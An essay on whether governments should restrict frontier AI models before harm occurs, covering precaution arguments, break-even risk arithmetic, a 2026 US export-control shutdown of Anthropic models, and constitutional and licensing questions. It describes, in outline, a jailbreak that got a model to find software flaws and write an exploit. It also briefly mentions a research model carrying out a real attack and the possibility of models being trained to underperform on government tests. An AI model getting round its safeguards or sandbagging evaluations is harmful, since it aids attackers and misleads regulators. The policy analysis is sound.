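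People can learn some things only by going ahead with a project. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) compares two kinds of uncertainty. Biologists can study a forest's plants without cutting it down, but an oil company can't find out whether a seabed holds oil without drilling. When only the project can supply the information, the case for going ahead with some of it becomes stronger. It then matters how much of the project is needed, and a few exploratory wells may be enough.

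Evaluators can measure a model's skill at hacking without releasing it, but as Amodei has said, some abilities come to light only after a million people have used a model. Staged access to a closed model lets the developer learn from use and still withdraw the model. The argument from irreversibility is therefore strong against publishing the weights of a model that may be dangerous, and much weaker against letting a few hundred organisations use the model on the developer's computers.

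A restriction can also cause permanent losses. If it delays a life-saving medicine by a year, people die whom the medicine would have saved. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, warns that the effects of regulating model development may be impossible to undo, since the few companies it favours could become too powerful to challenge. Any comparison of restricting and waiting has to count the permanent losses from both.

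### Precaution and the vulnerable world

Environmental law has a rule for acting under uncertainty, called the precautionary principle. Governments adopted a modest version in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This counters the view that governments should do nothing until a catastrophe proves the danger, but officials must still work out which measures are cost-effective.

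Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would forbid any activity until someone had shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that such a rule forbids everything, including the precautions. A ban on a model that might help design a pathogen could also prevent people from using it to design a vaccine, so nobody can show that the ban is safe either.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made a more radical argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb with glass, metal and a battery. Physicists in the 1930s did not know that building one would be hard. Among billions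 of people, a few would have used such a bomb, and no government could have watched everyone.

The argument can hold even if each new technology is very probably harmless, because it concerns the combined risk of many inventions over time. If each of 100 technologies independently had a 1 percent chance of being a black ball, the chance of drawing at least one would be 63 percent. A good record so far is weak reassurance, because any civilisation that still exists will find that it has not yet drawn one.

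But the same reasoning would apply to almost any new technology, and Bostrom presents it only as a hypothesis. The remedies he considers include surveillance of nearly everyone and much stronger world government, which he acknowledges carry grave dangers of their own. Restricting a frontier model while only a few companies can build one would be far less intrusive, which is a reason to act early if a black ball is coming.

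AI hacking doesn't so far look like what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. An open-weight model roughly as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview has been available since August 2026, and civilisation hasn't collapsed. Biology is closer to a black ball, since one successful attacker could kill millions before anyone had a defence.

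### The break-even chance

A government can weigh these considerations with a simple rule. It should restrict a model if

chance of catastrophe × loss × share of it prevented > benefits given up

Here the chance is the one that applies while the restriction lasts, and the share prevented is how much of the expected loss the restriction would remove. The chance at which the two sides are equal is

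break-even chance = benefits given up ÷ (loss × share prevented)

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a restriction would prevent half of the expected loss, and the public would give up $10 billion of benefits. The restriction would break even if the chance of catastrophe without it were 10 ÷ (1,000 × 0.5), or 2 percent. US agencies value a prevented death at about $13 million, so $1 trillion represents about 77,000 lives.

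The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Break-even chance |
|---|---|
| $1 trillion loss, half prevented, $10 billion given up | 2% |
| Only a tenth prevented | 10% |
| $100 billion given up | 20% |
| $100 billion loss | 20% |
| $16 trillion loss | 0.125% |
| $100 billion given up and only a twentieth prevented | Over 100%, so never worthwhile |

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. Someone who has a pandemic in mind will therefore demand far less evidence before restricting a model than someone thinking of a very bad cyberattack, and both may be reasoning correctly.

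If a government blocks one company's model for a year but an equally capable open-weight model appears after three months, the restriction can prevent only about a quarter of that year's risk. The break-even chance then doubles to 4 percent, although the lost benefits would also shrink because customers could switch to the open-weight model.

The lost benefits may also be much larger than $10 billion. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year. If a model would help a treatment that prevents 1 percent of those deaths arrive one month sooner, blocking the model would lead to about 8,300 more deaths. Valued at $13 million per life, that loss is $108 billion, which raises the break-even chance to almost 22 percent.

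When possible losses are extreme, the rule can justify almost anything. The lives of all eight billion people, valued in the same way, come to about $104 quadrillion. A restriction that would halve the risk of human extinction would therefore be worth $10 billion if that risk were more than about one in five million. Counting future generations would lower this threshold further. Nobody can measure a chance that small, so the decision would depend on what someone was willing to assert. Someone else could assert an equal chance that the restriction would cause extinction by holding back a defence against a future plague.

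One solution is to ignore any possible disaster unless there is evidence for it, such as a measured ability, a past accident or a plausible account of each step from the model to the disaster. This stops people from winning the argument with large numbers alone. But it could also lead a government to dismiss a danger that has no precedent, the kind that worries Bostrom most.

### The case for waiting

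The best arguments for waiting accept that AI could be dangerous and question whether restricting a particular model would help.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued for judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other software. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of success without the model and 2.2 percent with it, withholding the model lowers that chance by only 0.2 percentage points. They examined studies of several kinds of misuse and found that most had not made this comparison and had often ignored existing defences, such as spam filters that catch fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

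This was a fair criticism in early 2024, when trials had found no clear uplift. It is now much weaker for hacking, where researchers have measured what the models add. It still partly holds for biology, because novices with AI did much better on written tasks but no better at completing the main sequence of tasks in a laboratory.

Lawmakers have put a version of the idea into two bills. The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives and a bill before the Illinois General Assembly have the same exclusion for publicly available information. The exclusion makes sense for a fact in a textbook, but it is harder to apply to advice on why one person's experiment failed, because every fact in the advice may be public even though nobody has published the advice itself.

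Waiting for evidence also keeps models available to people who would use them for defence. Ramakrishnan expects that once strong hacking models are common, it may often be better to publish one, because responsible people could gain more from it than attackers would. Strict liability would still discourage publication, because the developer would pay for attacks made with the model but receive nothing for attacks it prevented. Project Glasswing showed that a company can give selected defenders many of these benefits without publishing weights, but small organisations and independent researchers are the least likely to be selected.

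Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, objects to selecting models at all. Replying to Anderljung and colleagues, he argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen or an AI model, will never do harm. He therefore expects a rule requiring safe models to lead companies to keep the full model for themselves and offer everyone else a restricted service. People inside those companies would have far more power than the public and could use the full model to build the next one faster. Others would try to get the full model through theft, bribery or control of the licensing body. Howard fears that the law-abiding majority would lose access while rich or ruthless people would not, as happened to some extent with encryption in the 1990s.

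He would regulate how people use models instead. Companies would have to disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments would secure things like DNA printers. He thinks securing them would be a smaller and less invasive job than controlling the world's computers.

Some of Howard's argument has held up well. Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, and it still decides which organisations can use the version of its best model that has fewer safeguards. An official who can block models may also abuse that power. But open-weight models trail the best public ones by only a few months, so power has not become as concentrated as Howard feared. That may be partly because nobody enacted the licences he opposed.

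Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it, has held up less well. A research model that OpenAI had no plans to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Howard could reply that testing is a kind of use, but then a rule about use would have to cover what companies do internally, much as the rules he opposes would. Howard also predicted that people could get around limits on computing power by pooling their home computers, but the strongest open-weight models still come from companies with large data centres.

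### Lessons from false alarms

Sceptics also point to earlier alarms about AI. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly fluent paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Amodei, who now wants governments to be able to block models, was one of its developers. OpenAI released larger versions in stages. In August, two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model and estimated that the computing had cost about $50,000. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

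GPT-2 was harmless by later standards. It often lost track of its subject within a page, and people who wanted to mislead the public could write more convincing lies themselves. Another reason to be cautious about claims that a model is too dangerous to release is that developers get publicity from making them.

The episode is weaker evidence against early restriction than it first appears. The delay lasted nine months and did little harm. OpenAI was wrong mainly about timing, since machine-written spam and impersonation became common once better models arrived. Its concern was also based on little more than samples of the model's writing, whereas the concern about hacking in 2026 is based on working exploits and on cases where models have taken over simulated networks and entered real companies' systems.

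Other false alarms have done much more harm. In 1976, the US government feared a deadly influenza pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine gave roughly one in 100,000 of them a serious nerve disorder. But false alarms may be less common than critics suppose. In 2007, Hansen and colleagues examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks, and judged only four to be clearly needless. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question.

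### Rules that state their evidence in advance

In September 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities had not yet emerged, and that the country should rely on tort law, the law of civil injuries. By 2026, he thought such abilities were emerging and that rules were urgently needed before harm occurred.

A conditional rule, or if-then commitment, specifies in advance what evidence should prompt such a change. If a model has a certain ability, the developer must delay it until certain protections are in place. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls the ability a tripwire. The primer suggests that people who disagree about the danger could still accept the same rule, because someone who expects the ability soon also expects protections soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects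 to pay for little more than the tests.

It is hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. Evaluators can't run the most direct test, which would be to give determined amateurs a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and see how many succeeded. Instead, they can set people similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism. They can also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise novices by text message, which shows where good advice matters most. They can then use the transcripts to write questions for a quick automatic test.

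Most tests are much easier than making a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, provided the evaluators tried hard to bring out its abilities. But a model that passes may still be some way short of the tripwire. Carnegie Endowment's primer therefore recommends a buffer, so that the protections apply when tests suggest a model is getting close. A wider buffer catches more dangerous models but delays more harmless ones.

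In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution, which shows that such a rule can work. Customers got a useful product, and Anthropic acted without waiting for proof that somebody could use it to build a weapon. But Anthropic wrote the rule, ran the tests and interpreted the results itself, and its decision did not bind anyone else.

Conditional rules largely answer people who worry about acting on speculation, since no restriction takes effect without evidence. They also give people who fear a catastrophe a way to act before one happens. But the two groups still have to agree on a threshold, and they disagree about how much loss to risk for how much benefit. Howard's objection also remains, because somebody has to judge the tests and somebody has to hold the unrestricted model.

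A good rule would also state what evidence would end a restriction. Genetic research offers a partial precedent. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to the riskiest experiments in moving genes between organisms, which they feared might create new diseases. The US National Institutes of Health replaced the halt with strict guidelines in 1976, and began to relax them within three years as the feared diseases failed to appear. For AI, a restriction could end when safeguards had withstood outside attack for a set period, or when most hospitals and utilities had installed the relevant repairs. A restriction would prevent little once a rival had published an equally dangerous model, but ending every restriction at that point would let the least careful developer decide when everyone else could release.

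## Blocking a model under existing law: the United States in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced two frontier models offline, although Congress had never passed a law on blocking dangerous models. The Commerce Department used export law, which controls what American companies send abroad. The models were back online within three weeks, but the department reserved the right to do this again.

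### From voluntary review to shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on secret tests of their hacking ability. A developer may let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section describing them authorises a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

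According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Trump had scrapped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued it would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. The tests also cover only hacking, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not itself qualify a model.

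A week after the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the main sentence of which is quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model to any other country or to transfer it to a "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

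Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so that night it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, even though the rule was about foreigners.

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. The different treatment makes some sense, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

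In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

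### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and the administration turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

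Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, describes a much smaller problem, a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, which programmers do every day. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

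Anthropic then tested eight other models on the same tasks. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models could find the same flaws, and all eight could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had already signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

This is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little they did not already have, but weaker evidence that the same technique could not have unlocked something worse. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusual, but Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Officials also had to decide before anyone had done two weeks of testing.

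The government has not published its own analysis. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler, when pressed, said another part of the department, its testing centre CAISI, assessed models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own experts thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had prompted the order.

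Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be using. No company can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would mean withdrawing all models. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a way to score jailbreaks. Under the current proposal, a jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are accurate.

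Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also stops harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

### How an export rule reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing rules, but it can move faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Kessler told the committee that the letters do not need formal approval from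 the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

Lutnick's letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. The first, in the 2018 Act, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in BIS's regulations, lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

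The second power is a poor legal basis for the letter. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadian lawyers and British nurses.

The department relied on the deemed-export rule to cover foreigners inside the United States. Under this rule, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled technology or source code to a Chinese colleague counts as exporting it to China. The rule does not apply to colleagues who are American citizens or permanent residents.

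The technology has to be "released", though, and it is doubtful that using Fable 5 releases it, since the weights stay on the company's computers. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. The bill would be unnecessary if the law already covered remote access. It was still pending in June.

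Much therefore depends on what Commerce was controlling.

| Possible target | People affected | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who work with them, and anyone sent a copy | Customers never receive the weights |
| Certain answers, such as working exploits | Foreign users who ask for them | The letter named the models, not any kind of answer |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long said that remote use is not an export |

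Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the authority plausible. The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. Some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might also fit, since the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. But Rozenshtein thought it far from clear that remote use was an export. To justify cutting off all foreign users, the department would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the dangerous answers.

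Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, noting that BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access amounts to giving them the technology. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer translates into object code that is very hard for people to read. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a patient engineer can sometimes recover the source from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with Fable 5 one.

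The two disagree less than it seems. Rozenshtein wrote before the letter's text was public, and the powers he found plausible would support a narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. A control on weights alone would have left customers unaffected but shut out Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to repair the safeguards. The essay has the better argument about the order as written.

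Other laws may not have worked better. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners, and the Treasury already uses it to keep some cloud services from Russia. But the act exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. Mayer Brown suggests BIS could instead publish a temporary control describing the models it is concerned about. Other developers would then know what the government was looking for, but the doubt about remote use would remain.

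No court is publicly known to have ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the government's statutory powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

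Courts usually dismiss a case when the dispute is over. Legion could argue that this dispute isn't over, because Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. Even so, such cases are difficult because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency for acting arbitrarily. That leaves a customer mainly with arguments that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

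### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone but, at the government's request, began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Altman publicly called this "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

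OpenAI waited without being ordered to, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models. When Kessler was asked in July what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the executive order's process.

The government reportedly finished the details of that process in early August but did not publish them. It has reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a hostile government could learn what worries American officials. Those reasons don't apply to who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can object.

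On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and criteria the department had used, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), published by Congressman Liccardo's office. On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials in a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They asked how the government would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could submit its own evidence or appeal. They also asked about the legal basis for changes to a model that officials request informally while an export control remains possible. They requested an answer within 30 days.

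In September, the administration took a different approach when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the government calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

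The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December, each company must form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) points out that companies face no penalty for missing these deadlines.

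Like embedded evaluators, auditors could catch problems before a model is finished. But each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor who finds something alarming would have no power under the accord to stop a release.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government has created a de facto licensing system because it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets the model early and when the public can have it. R Street, which usually wants less regulation, similarly said the June order amounted to the mandatory approval that Trump had just disclaimed.

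A licensing system forbids an activity until an official permits it. Anthropic was in that position from 12 to 30 June, because the letter required a licence. OpenAI's position was similar, although it could legally have launched GPT-5.6 in full without approval. It still waited for approval, and the request was hard to refuse because it came from officials who had just shut down a competitor's product.

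It is less clear whether this continued after the summer. By early December, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still the only models the government had forced offline. Because the August framework is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the companies needed anyone's approval for the models they released in the autumn. Even without a threat, companies have reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect that a developer that stays out may be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*).

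The June letter, which critics often say contradicted the executive order, went against the order's spirit but probably not its text. The order's disclaimer applies only to the section that contains it, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Commerce claimed to be using one of those powers.

In one respect, Anthropic was worse off than a company with a licence, because it had to satisfy the government without getting the security that a licence usually provides. The government had reportedly approved Fable 5 before its release, but this protected the company for only three days. A drug company can normally expect notice and a hearing before the regulator withdraws a product's approval, although the health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it poses an imminent hazard.

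### Favouritism

Anthropic and the administration were already fighting when the letter arrived. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a label it had never given an American company before. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, celebrated publicly after the June order.

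Judges have taken different views of the Pentagon's label. Law360's *Judge Wary Of DOD Excuse For Anthropic Security Risk Label* reports that a federal judge in California seemed to doubt that the label was based on a real threat rather than retaliation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington later let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider.

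None of this shows why Lutnick sent the letter. The suspicion rests partly on Anthropic's finding that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, the government had approved the release days earlier, and it lifted the controls after 18 days. It also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. This was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received, but Sacks says Anthropic had already turned down a request. The law firm Steptoe reports that Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had worked in the administration, was unsure about the motive.

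That uncertainty is a drawback of acting in secret. If Lutnick had published a standard and applied it to every comparable model, people could have checked whether Anthropic was getting special treatment. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who counts one party's national committee, but not the other's, as a trusted partner before an election. It offers no evidence that anyone has done this, but such favoritism would be hard to detect under an unpublished framework.

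### Pushing customers towards Chinese models

The five senators worried that sudden shutdowns would lead customers to choose Chinese models. They reported that the share price of one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after the June order. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July attack because American models refused to help.

The evidence that the shutdown drove customers to China is weak. A share price reflects what investors expected, which may not match what customers did. The refusals came from the companies' own safeguards, not the export order, although the senators suspect that uncertainty about the government makes companies more cautious.

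The worry is still reasonable. No government can switch off an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded, and the best of these are Chinese. Losing Mythos 5 also hurt allies' cyber defences, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A foreign bank that depended on the model for security now has a reason to keep an alternative ready. That could be another American model, but switching to one would not help if the bank fears the US government more than it fears any one company.

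Spencer Fane advises companies to plan for this in their contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to show that they could switch to another model. More predictable rules would also help. Airlines can tolerate the risk that a regulator will ground an aircraft because they know roughly what would cause a grounding and what would end it.

### Are weights, code and answers speech?

Even if Congress gave officials a clear power to block models, the First Amendment would limit how they used it. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think courts would probably protect a model's training algorithms but not its weights.

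This distinction comes from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. In the 1999 ruling that never became final, the judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. They did not extend this reasoning to object code, which gives instructions only to a machine. Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech, but said that the government may regulate what the code does. In 2001, one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

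Engineers write, discuss and teach training algorithms, but nobody reads a trillion weights that way, so weights look more like object code. A developer could object that a language model's whole function is to produce language. Researchers also study published weights and share what they find, so a developer that publishes weights for study probably has a better claim to protection than one that sells access.

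Mark and Scher doubt that courts would give a model speech rights of its own, but its users have speech rights, including a right to receive information. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the rights of the readers, not those of the foreign authors. An American who lost access to Fable 5 might make a similar claim about its answers, and a much stronger one about text they wrote with its help.

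Even so, the government could restrict a model because of what it does. When a rule targets something other than the message, courts usually ask whether it serves an important purpose and whether it burdens much more speech than necessary. Stopping a model from writing exploits would easily pass the first test. A ban on the entire model might fail the second if a filter would be enough, as it apparently was for Fable 5. The government would also reply that its order never applied to American users and that Anthropic chose to cut them off, so a court would have to decide how much choice the company had.

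A rule about the viewpoints in a model's answers would be much harder to defend, because courts almost never allow the government to favour one viewpoint over another. The Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of release, and points to an earlier executive order against "woke AI".

### The rule against prior restraint

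American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before anyone hears it. They generally prefer to let people speak and deal with any unlawful harm afterwards, which is the opposite of the reasoning for preemptive restriction. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, even though the government said publication would endanger national security.

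Mark and Scher think this rule would be a serious obstacle to classifying AI research as secret. The government would have to show that publishing the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A small yearly chance of disaster might not qualify, no matter how many people the disaster could kill. The word "imminent" in the federal proposals raises the same problem.

They are more optimistic about a system for approving models, which they compare to other kinds of administrative permission. The Supreme Court has let governments require permits for some speech, provided they follow strict procedures. In a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors, the Court said that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court itself to ban a film, and must prove there that the film is unprotected. The judges must then decide promptly. In later cases, the Court added that officials need definite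 standards, so that they cannot refuse permits to people they dislike.

The June letter had none of these features. It applied until further notice, set no standard for lifting the controls, and left it to Anthropic or its customers to go to court. If a court treated access to the model as protected speech, the letter would probably be unconstitutional on procedural grounds, even if the danger was real.

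### Reasons and a chance to appeal

Some limits apply whether or not a model is speech. The Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a system for approving models would need a new statute. Commerce can cite the 2018 Act's language on emerging technologies, and judges often defer to the government on national security, but Congress did not clearly say that this language covered the use of a chatbot.

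The Fifth Amendment also requires due process before the federal government takes someone's property. How much process a company is owed depends partly on what it already has, so a company with a product on sale and customers under contract has a stronger claim than one still waiting for approval. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to define exactly when a developer becomes entitled to release a model.

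National security does not remove this right. In 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled two years later that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic similarly complained that the June letter gave no details of the danger, but unlike Ralls, it was able to argue its case in meetings with officials afterwards.

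Officials can sometimes act first and hold the hearing later. In 1981, the Supreme Court allowed inspectors to close dangerous mines immediately because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. An emergency order against a model could work the same way, taking effect within hours and expiring after a few weeks unless a judge extended it. The government could give the company its reasons in writing. It would not have to publish a jailbreak that attackers could copy, since judges can examine secret evidence in private. Amodei's June proposal also included protection against arbitrary decisions, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee access to the courts whichever law the government uses.

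The appeal would have to be fast to be useful. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, and an ordinary federal lawsuit can take longer than that to reach its first hearing.

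## Licences and approval before release

A statute could give developers what Lutnick's June letter did not, including a written standard and a quick appeal. It could also require companies to get permission before releasing a model, so that officials would rarely have to order one withdrawn.

Any licensing law has to specify who needs a licence, what they must submit and who checks it. It also has to set the standard for approval, a deadline, the conditions that follow approval and a route of appeal. Governments have been making these choices for drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades, and their choices have varied.

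### Drugs, airliners and reactors

| | New drug | New airliner | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company needs permission | Before trials on people, and again before sale | Before the aircraft carries passengers | Before construction and before operation |
| Who does the tests | The company, whose data the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks | The manufacturer, with some of its employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | The company, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews the design and inspects the site |
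| What decides | Evidence that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Detailed written rules for the aircraft's parts and systems | "Adequate protection" of the public |
| Usual time for a decision | About 8 to 12 months, after years of trials | 5 to 9 years | Several years |
| What follows approval | Reports of side effects, and sometimes limits on who may supply the drug | Inspections and compulsory repairs | Inspectors stationed at the plant |

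Drug regulation requires permission before the dangerous part of testing, which is giving a new drug to people. The company must first send the FDA its plans and wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. No equivalent rule covers AI testing, although the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests with the safeguards off.

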